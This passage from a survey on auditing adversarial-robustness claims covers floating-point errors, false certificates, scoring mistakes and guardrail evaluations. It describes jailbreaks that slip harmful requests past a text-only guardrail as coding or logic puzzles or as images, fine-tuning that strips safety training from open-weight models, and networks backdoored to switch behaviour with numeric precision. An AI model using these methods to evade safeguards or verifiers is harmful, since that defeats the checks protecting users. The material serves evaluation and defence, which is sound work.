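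Rescaling did not make every attack work. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also stops FGSM. Vanishing gradients explain the initial failure, but the follow-up reports that FGSM still failed, for unknown reasons, after the logits were divided by T. Because the follow-up's other attacks succeeded completely, FGSM's failure was not evidence of robustness.

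The original evaluation therefore did not use the attack as first published, which used the gradients of the logits. Using the published version would not have helped, because it also fails on distilled networks.

### Losses that limit rounding error

Dividing the logits by the temperature T works when the auditor knows T. Yu and Xu's 2023 loss, MIFPE, chooses the divisor automatically. At each attack step, it divides an image's logits by the gap between the two largest, which makes the gap 1, and then computes the cross-entropy. It treats the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient.

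Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether 1 is the best gap. Their version, T-MIFPE, scales the gap to a value t that makes the useful part of the gradient as large as possible compared with the rounding error. For two classes and an attack that has not yet succeeded, this means maximizing

$$\frac{1}{\Delta}\cdot\frac{t}{1+e^{t}}$$

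The expression reaches its maximum at t ≈ 1.28, but at t = 1 it is already at 97% of that maximum, so the new version can improve only slightly on the old one.

The paper compares losses on models that other groups published, using PGD with 100 steps, momentum and a shrinking step size. The table gives robust accuracy for five of the 15 CIFAR-10 models in the paper at a max-norm budget of 8/255. The AutoAttack figures come from a public leaderboard, and those runs used at least 4,900 steps.

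| Defense | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 63.18% | 60.51% | 60.10% | 60.09% | 60.04% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 43.57% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |

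For ordinary robust models the gains are small. On 14 of the 15 models, T-MIFPE lowers robust accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points compared with cross-entropy. It never beats AutoAttack, so a paper that already reports AutoAttack would not have to revise its result. T-MIFPE's main advantage is speed, since it usually comes within 0.4 points of AutoAttack with a small fraction of the steps. Relying on it alone is risky, because with MMA training it misses AutoAttack's result by more than 7 points. The strongest models in the comparison date from 2020 and 2021, so these findings may not hold for newer ones.

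Neural level sets is the exception. Attacking it with cross-entropy loss left 79.12% accuracy, close to the clean accuracy of 81.30%, while a simple margin loss left 40.07%. Using only cross-entropy would have made the defense appear nearly twice as robust.

Yu and colleagues attribute the weakness of cross-entropy to floating-point error. That is plausible for neural level sets but less clear for the other models. Adversarially trained networks tend to be unconfident, and a gap of 2 or 3 is far from the 32-bit limits. Rescaling also changes how much weight the attack gives to each wrong class, which could improve the search even in exact arithmetic. Running plain cross-entropy in 64-bit would separate the two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include that test.

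### Testing an attack for precision errors

An auditor can check for saturation with a few lines added to the attack loop:

```
z   = defended(adv)
top = z.topk(2).values
gap = (top[:, 0] - top[:, 1]).detach()
g   = gradient of cross_entropy(z, y) with respect to adv

print(gap.median(), gap.max())
print((g == 0).flatten(1).float().mean(1))     # share of exact zeros per image

rescaled = cross_entropy(z / (gap[:, None] + 1e-6), y)
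margin   = highest wrong logit - correct logit
```

The auditor should compare the number of exact zeros in the input gradient under cross-entropy with the number under the margin loss, because some zeros are legitimate, for example at a border pixel that the network ignores. If cross-entropy gives 100% zeros and the margin loss gives 5%, the softmax has saturated. This test misses logit gaps between about 17 and 104, where the gradient is non-zero but lacks the correct class's part, but the auditor can find those cases by checking the printed gaps.

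Repeating the attack with the weights and images converted to 64-bit numbers changes only the precision, so a large drop in robust accuracy points to rounding. But the result can stay the same even when rounding is the problem. If a distilled network's top two logits differ by 200, 64-bit arithmetic can store the second probability of 10⁻⁸⁷, but the top probability still rounds to 1. The gradient is no longer zero, but the attack can only use it to raise the wrong logits.

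One can rescale the logits by dividing them by the gap, which works at any level of confidence. Dividing by a fixed number such as 10 or 100 is cruder but suits a defense with a known temperature.

The margin loss has no exponentials, so saturation can't affect it. If the gaps between logits are small and the margin loss still does much better than cross-entropy in both 32-bit and 64-bit precision, rounding probably isn't why cross-entropy does worse. Maximizing cross-entropy may instead be leading the attack to the wrong points.

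Whichever change works, the auditor should score the resulting images on the original model at its original precision, because an image that fools only a 64-bit copy doesn't refute a claim about the 32-bit model.

### Certificates that assume exact arithmetic

A certificate is supposed to prove that an input has no adversarial example, which a failed attack can't do. A verifier is a program that searches for certificates, and it is sound if it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example. Most soundness proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic.

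Floating-point arithmetic can give wrong answers even on very simple sums. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. Added from left to right, it is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit, where 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Reordered as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, it is 1 in both. A network's output therefore depends slightly on the number format and on the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

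Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned such differences into false certificates. They attacked MIPVerify, a verifier that expresses the network as an optimization problem and has a commercial solver find the smallest margin within the budget. If that margin is positive, MIPVerify certifies the image. Their counterexamples take three steps:

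1. **Find an image that barely passes.** They take a certified test image and darken it by multiplying every pixel by a number α. A search finds a value of α at which MIPVerify certifies the image, although it refuses to certify one that is darker by less than 10⁻⁷. The smallest margin around the certified image is then barely above zero.
2. **Find the most dangerous neighbour.** They raise the margin that MIPVerify must prove until the proof just fails. The verifier then returns the image that made it fail, which lies within the budget and almost on the decision boundary.
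3. **Let rounding do the rest.** They add random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of that neighbour and keep any change that lowers the margin as PyTorch computes it. Each result stays within the budget. If the margin becomes negative, the network mislabels an image that MIPVerify had ruled out.

They tried 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with five ways of computing the network's convolutions, and 82 of the 320 attempts succeeded. Winograd convolution, the fastest method, has the largest rounding errors and accounted for 32 of the successes. In 18 cases step 3 was unnecessary, because PyTorch already mislabelled the neighbour from step 2.

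These results disprove the guarantee, but they are weak evidence about the share of test images that are robust. Each counterexample requires darkening an image to the exact brightness at which the verifier only just accepts it. CROWN, another verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, so its looser bounds prevented false guarantees here.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, needed no altered images. A linear classifier has an exact certified radius, the distance to its decision boundary:

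$$R=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

This formula has no margin for rounding error, so if the computer rounds R up, some points inside the computed radius lie across the boundary. The paper's search for such points starts at the computed radius in the direction of the boundary and tries neighbouring floating-point values. It found them for more than half of the inputs to random linear classifiers, up to 23% of inputs to a linear classifier on MNIST, and up to 15% of inputs to a neural network.

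Those rates count an attack as successful when the perturbation's length, computed in floating point, is at most R, so some successes may come from rounding the length down. A stricter test that uses a guaranteed upper bound on the length gave lower rates, but they were still above zero. The adversarial examples can be inside the radius by as little as the 13th decimal place, so the finding matters much more for the claim of a guarantee than for the reported accuracy.

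Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured the practical effect more directly by testing Tobler and colleagues' certifier, which is formally verified and computes in exact fractions. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the margin can change as the input changes, and certifies an input if its margin exceeds Lε.

Murray found false certificates on ordinary MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. His search over ordinary 8-bit images found none at the standard radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141.

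### When the attacker supplies the network

Rounding becomes a much bigger problem if the attacker chooses the weights, for example when a company accepts outside models based on a certificate. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST model and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two almost cancel, and the Lipschitz constant doesn't change. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes most of the detail in the hidden values before the subtraction.

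Altering the model lowered its accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. Murray found adversarial examples for 24 of them. The same method produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of the certified images. These counts are lower bounds, because the search can miss counterexamples.

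Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes completely with the number format. A neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ detects 32-bit arithmetic and switches on a backdoor. One such network had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Ten verifier configurations failed to detect such a backdoor when it was set to trigger at a precision different from the verifier's.

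By their account, earlier networks by Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited errors in the verifier's solver. They fooled MIPVerify and two other tested verifiers that rely on optimization, but not the ones that only propagate bounds from layer to layer. The new backdoors fooled both kinds because they exploit differences between the network's mathematical definition and how it actually runs.

Floating-point rounding can also invalidate the certificates of randomized smoothing. This method classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes the most common label, and derives a certified radius from the size of the majority. The proof assumes exact Gaussian noise, which floating-point addition cannot produce. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, constructed a case where the certified radius was 1.26 but an adversarial example existed at a distance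 of 0.8. They also showed how to use the same weakness to obtain false certificates on CIFAR-10.

### Repairs

Jin and colleagues show that no fixed reduction of the computed radius makes a certificate safe from floating-point error, because the error grows with the number of inputs and operations. In their experiments, the errors ranged from 10⁻¹³ to 10³, and some attacks still worked after they subtracted 0.1 from the radius.

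They fix this with interval arithmetic. For each number the program keeps a lower bound, which it always rounds down, and an upper bound, which it always rounds up. Dividing the lower bound on |w·x + b| by the upper bound on ‖w‖ gives a radius that can't be too large. This accounts for rounding errors in the certifier, but not necessarily for those in the network.

The order of addition can change a 32-bit sum. Adding 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴ gives 512, and interval arithmetic also returns exactly 512. If the hardware adds 2²⁴ first, each later 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0, which is outside the interval. Szász and colleagues used a detector of this form, and all ten verifier configurations failed on it. They argue that a practical verifier must know the exact order of operations in the deployed system, but they offer no complete fix.

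Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant L and adds a bound D on how far rounding can move the margin anywhere within ε of the input. An input passes only if its margin exceeds Lε + D. In his tests, this check rejected every certificate he had refuted and took milliseconds per image. Certified accuracy fell little except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements of the model in 64-bit precision recovered most of the loss. He proved the theory in a proof assistant, but the Python program that applies it is not formally verified.

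For randomized smoothing, Voráček and Hein give a sound method that is about as fast as the standard unsound one when inputs take values from a fixed set, as in image files. On the image classifiers they tested, the two methods gave very similar certificates. This agrees with Murray's result that rounding seldom changes the published numbers unless someone has designed the network to exploit it.

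Jia and Rinard also suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes, so that every implementation computes the same result. This eliminates the rounding problem but requires a different kind of network, and training such networks to be robust is less well studied.

### Testing verifiers for ordinary bugs

Ordinary coding mistakes can do more damage than rounding errors. According to the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference code of GloRo, a well-known Lipschitz-based defense. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust at a radius of 1.58, but an attack found adversarial examples within that radius for an even larger share of the images.

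The power method is a common way to estimate L, but according to the survey, it approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small. If the margin is 2 and the true L is 4, the certified radius should be 0.5, but an estimate of 2 doubles it to 1. Gram iteration avoids this error because it approaches the value from above.

Verifiers were long hard to test on hard cases, because when no attack found a counterexample, nobody could tell whether a certificate was true. To address this, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 small networks to mislabel chosen points near certain inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept 206 counterexamples that strong attacks had missed. Any certificate for an input with one of these counterexamples is false.

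The test exposed false certificates from three established verifiers. Two, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, shared a library that treated every average-pooling window as moving by its own width. When a network's window moved by a different amount, the library gave wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the error. The third was the 2023 version of Marabou. Its developers suspect the connection to an outside solver but have not found the cause.

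An annual competition for verifiers has adopted the benchmark. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance in that year's set had a counterexample, so any certificate probably indicated a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes the benchmark again.

As a simpler first check, an auditor of a certified defense should attack every certified image within its certified radius, using the deployed model at its real precision and on its real hardware. One successful attack disproves the certificate. Batch size also matters, because one of the backdoored networks by Szász and colleagues had 0.11% accuracy in PyTorch on a graphics card when it processed one image at a time, and 98.11% when it processed ten.

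Failing to find such an image is weaker evidence, because an attack can miss one that exists. Neither AutoAttack nor a PGD attack with 5,000 steps and 1,000 random restarts found any of the 206 planted counterexamples, even on networks with no more than 75 input values.

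## Checking which examples are counted and how results are combined

An attack can work as intended and still lead to a wrong robust accuracy if the evaluation code chooses the wrong images, records the wrong outcome for some of them, or combines the results incorrectly. Checks on the input, the gradients and the arithmetic don't catch these mistakes. To find them, the auditor usually needs the result for every image, because the final percentage doesn't show which images were counted or how each one was scored.

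### Sampling error

Strong attacks are slow, so many papers test only part of the test set. If a defense scores p on n randomly chosen images, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a robust accuracy of 60%, the 95% confidence interval is ±9.6 points with 100 images, ±3 points with 1,000 and ±1 point with 10,000. A defense that scores 60% on 100 images could easily score 52% or 68% on the full test set under the same attack.

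The formula fails near 0% and 100%. If the attack succeeds on all 100 images in a sample, the formula gives an interval of ±0, but the attack could still fail on as much as 3% of the full test set.

Testing two defenses on the same images makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose they score 60% and 57% on 1,000 images. With separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points, and the gap could be chance. With the same sample, the difference depends only on the images where one defense succeeds and the other fails. If the first defense alone succeeds on 40 images and the second alone on 10, the standard error is 0.7 points, and the gap is very unlikely to be chance. Most researchers already have the data for this comparison but publish only the two percentages.

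The confidence interval accounts only for the choice of images, not the strength of the attack. A critic often needs only a small sample to refute a claim. If a paper claims 60% accuracy under attack and a corrected attack leaves only 5 of 100 random images correctly classified, sampling error can't explain the difference.

### Random subsets and selected ones

A random subset is a fair sample if the evaluator draws it before seeing any results. Publishing the list of image numbers lets others repeat the test. Taking the first 1,000 images in the file is usually fine too, unless the file is sorted by class.

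Selection by outcome is different, because the error it causes doesn't shrink with more images. The most common case is testing only images that the model classifies correctly without an attack. This saves time and does no harm if the final score still counts the other images as errors. If it leaves them out, it can reverse the order of two defenses:

| Defense | Correct before the attack | Correct after the attack | Share of correct images that survive | Robust accuracy |
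|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 100 | 54 | 60% | 54% |
| B | 70 of 100 | 49 | 70% | 49% |

Defense B labels fewer attacked images correctly, but it looks 10 points better in the fourth column because its test leaves out more of the difficult images.

An evaluation can also leave out images by accident. An attack may run out of time on some of them, or the program may skip a batch that caused an error. If the attack takes longest on the images that resist it, dropping those images makes the defense look worse than it is. An auditor should print the number of images counted next to every score and check that it is the same for every attack and defense.

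### Attacking the wrong label

PGD raises the loss for whatever label the evaluator gives it, which should be the true label. If the code passes the model's own prediction instead, nothing changes for images that the model classifies correctly. For misclassified images, the attack pushes the image away from the wrong label that the model predicted.

EMPIR, a defense by Sen and colleagues, combines networks with different numerical precision. Its evaluation gave the attack the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so the attack sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues broke EMPIR and twelve other defenses in 2020.

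Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and an attack that uses the true labels fools it on 50 of those. The 20 misclassified images stay wrong, so robust accuracy is 30%. An attack that uses predicted labels fools the model on the same 50 images, but it may also correct some of the 20 misclassified ones. For example, the model may classify a cat as a dog, with a probability of 0.45 for dog and 0.40 for cat. The attack lowers the score for dog until cat scores highest, which makes the prediction correct. If this happens on 8 images, measured robust accuracy is 38%.

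The inflation can't exceed the model's clean error rate, which is 20 points here, so it matters most for models with low clean accuracy. The error is seldom visible in published figures, since 38% is a possible robust accuracy for a model with 80% clean accuracy. It shows only when the attack is weak. If the attack fooled the model on 5 of the 80 correctly classified images and made it classify 8 of the other 20 correctly, robust accuracy would be 83%, which is higher than clean accuracy.

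A direct test is to count the images that were wrong before the attack and right after it. For a deterministic model the count should be zero, because the attacker can always leave an image alone. Scoring can enforce this:

```
clean_ok = defended(x).argmax(1) == y
adv_ok   = defended(adv).argmax(1) == y
print((~clean_ok & adv_ok).sum())          # mistakes the attack corrected
robust_accuracy = (clean_ok & adv_ok).float().mean()
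```

In the example, this gives 30% even if the attack still uses the wrong labels. An auditor should correct the labels anyway, since an attack that starts from a misclassified image needs only to leave the image unchanged to succeed.

### The worst case for each image

Most evaluations run several attacks, and an attacker can use whichever one works on a given image. An image therefore counts as robust only if every attack fails on it.

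Suppose three attacks each fool a model on 30 of 100 images, and no two attacks fool it on the same image. Each attack leaves 70% accuracy, so the average and the best single attack are both 70%. But together the attacks fool the model on 90 images, which leaves 10%. If all three had fooled it on the same 30 images, the combined result would be 70%. The separate percentages are the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from them which case applies.

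Let c_{a,i} be 1 if image i survives attack a, and 0 if not. With N images,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_a c_{a,i}\;\le\;\min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_{a,i}\;\le\;\text{the average over attacks}$$

The left-hand side is the right measure because it is the lowest upper bound on true robustness that these attacks support. Adding a useless attack raises the average. In the example, a fourth attack that never fools the model raises it from 70% to 77.5%, while the combined result stays at 10%.

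The same rule applies to random restarts of a single attack. If PGD runs ten times from different starting points, one success is enough to count the example as broken. Code that averages the ten runs, or keeps only the last one, reports robust accuracy that is too high.

A randomized defense needs more care, because it makes some mistakes without any attack. If a defense errs independently on 2% of its random draws, 100 tries will produce at least one error on 87% of unmodified images. A rule that counts any error among many tries can therefore make such a defense look broken. To check for this, the auditor can apply the same rule to clean images and compare the two results.

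Only attacks that stay within the stated budget, under the stated distance measure, belong in the combined score.

### DeepSec

The best-documented case of bad scoring is in a survey, *DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019), which presented a platform for comparing attacks and defenses under uniform conditions. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper. The platform implements 16 attacks and 13 defenses, according to its project page, *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*. *DEEPSEC* tested them on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and concluded that all the defenses were "more or less effective".

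In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) argued that readers should ignore this conclusion and most of the tables behind it. Carlini presented the critique as a poster at the same conference.

His most serious objection is that the attacks never ran on the defenses. The instructions that Ling and colleagues published with their code show how this happened. The user trains an ordinary model, generates adversarial examples for it, and saves them. The user then prepares the defended models, which classify the saved examples.

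This procedure measures whether attacks transfer from an undefended model to a defended one. The paper called it a non-adaptive white-box evaluation, but even a non-adaptive white-box attack has to use the gradients of the model it attacks. Any change to a network can disrupt examples made for the old version, so high accuracy on this test is very weak evidence of robustness. According to Carlini, most of the defenses in the survey had 0% robustness to the best attacks known at the time.

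#### 134 images compared with 1,000

DeepSec tested each defense only on the adversarial examples that had fooled the undefended model, which made weak attacks look strong. Two of its attacks, LLC and ILLC, push an image toward the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. LLC takes one step and ILLC takes many. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, LLC succeeded on 134 of 1,000 images and ILLC on all 1,000.

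In an early draft of the critique, Carlini gives the accuracy of an adversarially trained model on both sets. It was 61.2% under LLC and 83.7% under ILLC, which gives these counts:

| | LLC | ILLC |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that fooled the undefended model | 134 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Of those, examples that also fooled the defended model | 52 | 163 |
| Reported attack success | 38.8% | 16.3% |

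ILLC fooled the defended model on three times as many images as LLC, even though LLC's reported success rate is more than twice as high. DeepSec gave no result for the 866 images on which LLC had failed to fool the undefended model. In principle, LLC's success rate over all 1,000 images could be anywhere from 5.2% to 91.8%. It is probably near the lower end, because an example that doesn't fool an undefended model is unlikely to fool a defended one.

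Sampling error doesn't explain the reversal, because the gap between the two attacks is more than 22 points, while the 95% interval around 38.8% with 134 images is about ±8 points. A random sample of 134 images would have given an imprecise but unbiased estimate.

#### Averages over different attackers

DeepSec ranked defenses by their average accuracy across all attacks. Some of these attacks limited the max norm of the perturbation, some its Euclidean norm, and some the number of pixels changed. Carlini calculated that an average robustness of 60% would then mean that an attacker fails 60% of the time when they pick one of these limits at random, with probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5% respectively, and then pick a random attack that uses it, which no real attacker would do.

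On CIFAR-10, a basic form of adversarial training had the best average, ahead of the PGD-based method of Mądry and colleagues. Earlier work had found the PGD-based method more robust under every distance measure. Averaging was only part of the problem, because Carlini also found three mistakes in DeepSec's version of the PGD-based defense. It trained on clean images as well as attacked ones, used a smaller network than the method requires, and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83.

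The average can also be unfair to a defense. The robustness claim for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 covers max-norm changes of up to 0.031, but DeepSec also tested the defense with changes of 0.1 and 0.2 and with attacks under other distance measures.

The draft describes a related problem with defenses that detect adversarial inputs instead of classifying them correctly. A detector can catch more attacks if its threshold allows more false alarms. DeepSec was supposed to adjust each detector to the same false-alarm rate, separately for each attack, but the reported rates ranged from 1.5% to 9.0%. Detection rates measured at such different false-alarm rates can't be averaged or ranked. Adjusting the threshold for each attack is also unrealistic, because a real detector's threshold has to be set before anyone knows which attack it will face.

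#### Variation between runs

DeepSec reported a 30.4% success rate for FGSM on MNIST with a budget of 0.3. Carlini reimplemented the attack and reached 66% on the same model. The next section covers disagreements between attack implementations, but the first thing to check is whether the gap could be due to chance.

Carlini ran DeepSec's FGSM code 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The published 30.4% is therefore typical of this code. His own result of 66% is almost five standard deviations above the average, so run-to-run variation doesn't explain the difference, and DeepSec's implementation was probably at fault.

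A standard deviation of 6.8 points is itself strange. FGSM makes no random choices, so it should give the same result every time on the same model and images. Even drawing 1,000 new images for each run would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. Something else must have changed between runs, perhaps the network's weights.

DeepSec published no error bars. If its other results varied as much as the FGSM results, two single runs would have to differ by about 19 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 95% level. Many of the differences in its tables are smaller than that.

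#### The reply

On GitHub, the owner of the DeepSec repository agreed with Carlini that security is a worst-case guarantee, which is the principle behind Carlini's objection to averages. Ling and colleagues later announced there that they had restructured all the code "for better readability and adaptability", but listed no corrected results. The project page invites users to report bugs and doesn't mention the critique.

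Carlini would keep the tables as evidence about transfer. This is reasonable if they are read as a defense's accuracy on a fixed set of saved examples, provided the code that generated those examples worked. But he examined four of the attacks and one of the defenses, and found at least one significant flaw in each.

### Refusals credited to a guardrail

Even when a language-model evaluation counts every response correctly, people can credit the wrong component for the result. A guardrail is a separate classifier that blocks requests that seem harmful, but the model behind it may also be trained to refuse them. If the two together refuse 91 of 100 harmful requests, that figure alone does not show how much the guardrail contributed.

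Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated guardrail blocks from model refusals. When a guardrail blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never answers. They counted exact copies of that message as blocks, then used a second language model to judge which of the remaining responses were refusals. Both counts can be made from the stored responses, without repeating the experiment.

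WildGuard, a text-only guardrail, was tested with two open-weight models on 100 harmful requests per setting. The attacks disguised each request as a programming exercise or a formal logic problem. In one setting, the request was sent as an image of text, and the guardrail received only a harmless placeholder.

| What the guardrail read | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share of refusals |
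|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The last row can't occur in a deployed system, because an attacker sends only the disguised version. It can easily occur in an evaluation, where the program has both versions and can pass the wrong one to the guardrail.

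A share of refusals isn't the same as harm prevented, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The guardrail may block a request that the model would have refused anyway. Their results without the guardrail give an idea of how often this happened with disguised requests:

| Model and disguise | Harmful responses without the guardrail | With the guardrail | Reduction | Requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
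| InternVL3, programming | 57 | 48 | 9 | 28 |
| InternVL3, logic | 39 | 25 | 14 | 30 |
| Pixtral, programming | 60 | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| Pixtral, logic | 51 | 31 | 20 | 30 |

The guardrail blocked 116 requests, and the number of harmful responses fell by 59. So roughly half of its blocks stopped a harmful answer, and in the other half the model would have refused or failed to give anything harmful. This is a net estimate, because the model's answers vary from run to run, and with 100 requests per row each reduction is uncertain by several points. When the guardrail read the original requests instead, the same calculation gives a reduction of 203, more than three times as large.

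When the model behind a guardrail refuses most attacks itself, the combined refusal rate can hide the guardrail's complete failure. With requests sent as images, InternVL3 refused 91 of 100 when paired with a text-only guardrail, which had blocked none of them. It refused all 100 when paired with a guardrail that also reads images, which had blocked 99. On Pixtral, which answers such requests more readily, attack success was 60% with no guardrail, 59% and 61% with two text-only guardrails, and 2% with the one that reads images.

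Evaluating a guardrail requires running the same requests with and without the guardrail. The evaluation also needs harmless requests, because a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. In tests on Google's Gemini models, the configuration with the best safety score refused 74–100% of harmless requests.

#### What the defense was allowed to read

Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect with ECSO, a defense for models that accept images. ECSO asks the model whether its first answer is harmful and, if so, has it write a new answer from a text caption of the image. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ECSO lowered attack success by 63 points when its internal steps received the original request. When they received the disguised request, the reduction was 3 points and not statistically significant.

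The researchers had collected those two results on different days, and the hosted model may have changed in between. They repeated four of the seven comparisons with both versions collected together and still found a gap of 23 to 49 points.

They had expected the original request to help ECSO recognize harm, but giving it only to the step that judges harm had no significant effect. In the two cases where the overall effect was large, most of it came from the step that writes the final answer, where the original request replaced the disguised attack. The model was then answering a plain harmful request, which it is good at refusing, but the evaluation counted the result as a defense against the disguised one. This is the same kind of mismatch as attacking one image and scoring another.

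These effects may differ in size elsewhere. The controlled comparison covers three kinds of defense, two models and two disguises, and a language model judged which responses were harmful. An audit of other released code found several places where the two versions of a request could be confused, but no other published result inflated this way.

### Results that depend on seeds and settings

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain it to answer harmful requests. Some safeguards try to make this retraining fail. An evaluation runs the retraining attack and scores the resulting model's harmfulness, with lower scores better for the defender. The attacker chooses the learning rate and the number of training examples and passes through them (epochs), so the score that matters is the highest one across those settings.

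*Representation Noising* (2024) introduces one such safeguard, RepNoise. An appendix describes an attack that defeats it using 10,000 examples and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The main results omit this attack because they were meant to cover settings in which other methods had succeeded, which is a poor basis for choosing attacks in a security evaluation. The attack's learning rate was well below 8 × 10⁻⁴, the level above which the model loses its ability to write and becomes useless to an attacker.

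The appendix also shows that the outcome depends strongly on the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. RepNoise withstood three epochs of retraining at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ with seed 17, but a single epoch at the same rate defeated it with seed 7. The main results all use seed 42 instead of averaging over several seeds, which the paper lists as a limitation.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) found that a single seed had also decided a comparison between RepNoise and another safeguard, BECON. RepNoise did better in two attack settings in the paper's main tables, so the researchers repeated both with two more seeds:

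| Attack setting | Safeguard | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 |

RepNoise did better only with the first seed, which produced the main tables. Three seeds are still too few to rank the averages. At 20 epochs the means differ by 6.8 points, but the standard error of RepNoise's mean alone is about 8.6 points. At the other setting the means are nearly equal. However, the table clearly shows that RepNoise is far less predictable than BECON.

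Whether the mean is the right summary depends on what the seed controls. If it controls the safeguard's training, the developer gets one particular model and can test it before releasing it. If it controls the attacker's retraining, the attacker can try several seeds and keep the most harmful result. The relevant score is then the highest in each row, which is 44.35 for RepNoise and 27.47 for BECON at 20 epochs.

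## Testing the attack code itself

An auditor can test an attack as a whole by running it on a model known to have adversarial examples. If the attack misses them, its failure to find any in the real defense is not evidence of robustness.

The simplest such model is linear. Suppose it computes the score w·x + b and gives the correct label whenever the score is positive. With a max-norm budget of ε, the attacker's best move is to shift every input value by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score to

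$$w\cdot x+b-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

If a linear classifier has weights 2, −1 and 1 and the score is 0.3, the absolute values of the weights sum to 4, so the label can change only when ε reaches 0.3/4 = 0.075. An attack that fails at ε = 0.1 therefore has a fault, perhaps a wrong sign or steps that are too small. If the attack succeeds at ε = 0.05, it has exceeded its budget. The input values need to be far enough from 0 and 1 that clipping doesn't affect the test.

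Running an attack on a linear model takes seconds and catches many coding errors in the attack. But a linear model has perfect gradients, so passing this test doesn't show that the attack will work on a defended network.

### The binarization test

Zimmermann and colleagues designed a test that keeps nearly all of the defended network. Most image classifiers end in a linear layer, or readout, that turns a list of internal values, the features, into logits. The binarization test replaces only this readout. For each test image it works as follows:

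1. **Keep the feature extractor.** This is every layer before the readout, including any part of the defense that those layers contain.
2. **Sample points around the image.** For most defenses, the test draws 999 random inner points, leaving a gap of 5% of the budget between them and the edge of the permitted region. It also draws one point at a corner of the region, where every colour value differs from the original by exactly ε.
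3. **Train a two-class readout.** The original image and the inner points form one class, and the corner point forms the other. If the readout can't separate them perfectly, the test skips the image.
4. **Run the original attack.** It starts from the original image and succeeds if it finds any permitted point that the new model puts in the corner point's class.

The corner point lies within the budget and gets a different label from the original image, so it is an adversarial example by construction. The attack doesn't have to find that exact point, since other points usually get the same label. But it has to work through the same layers as in the original evaluation, so if their gradients are useless, it will probably fail here too.

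The test also rescales the new readout so that its logits cover the same range as the original ones. Very large logits can make a weak attack fail, and a readout with small logits would hide that failure.

#### How hard the test should be

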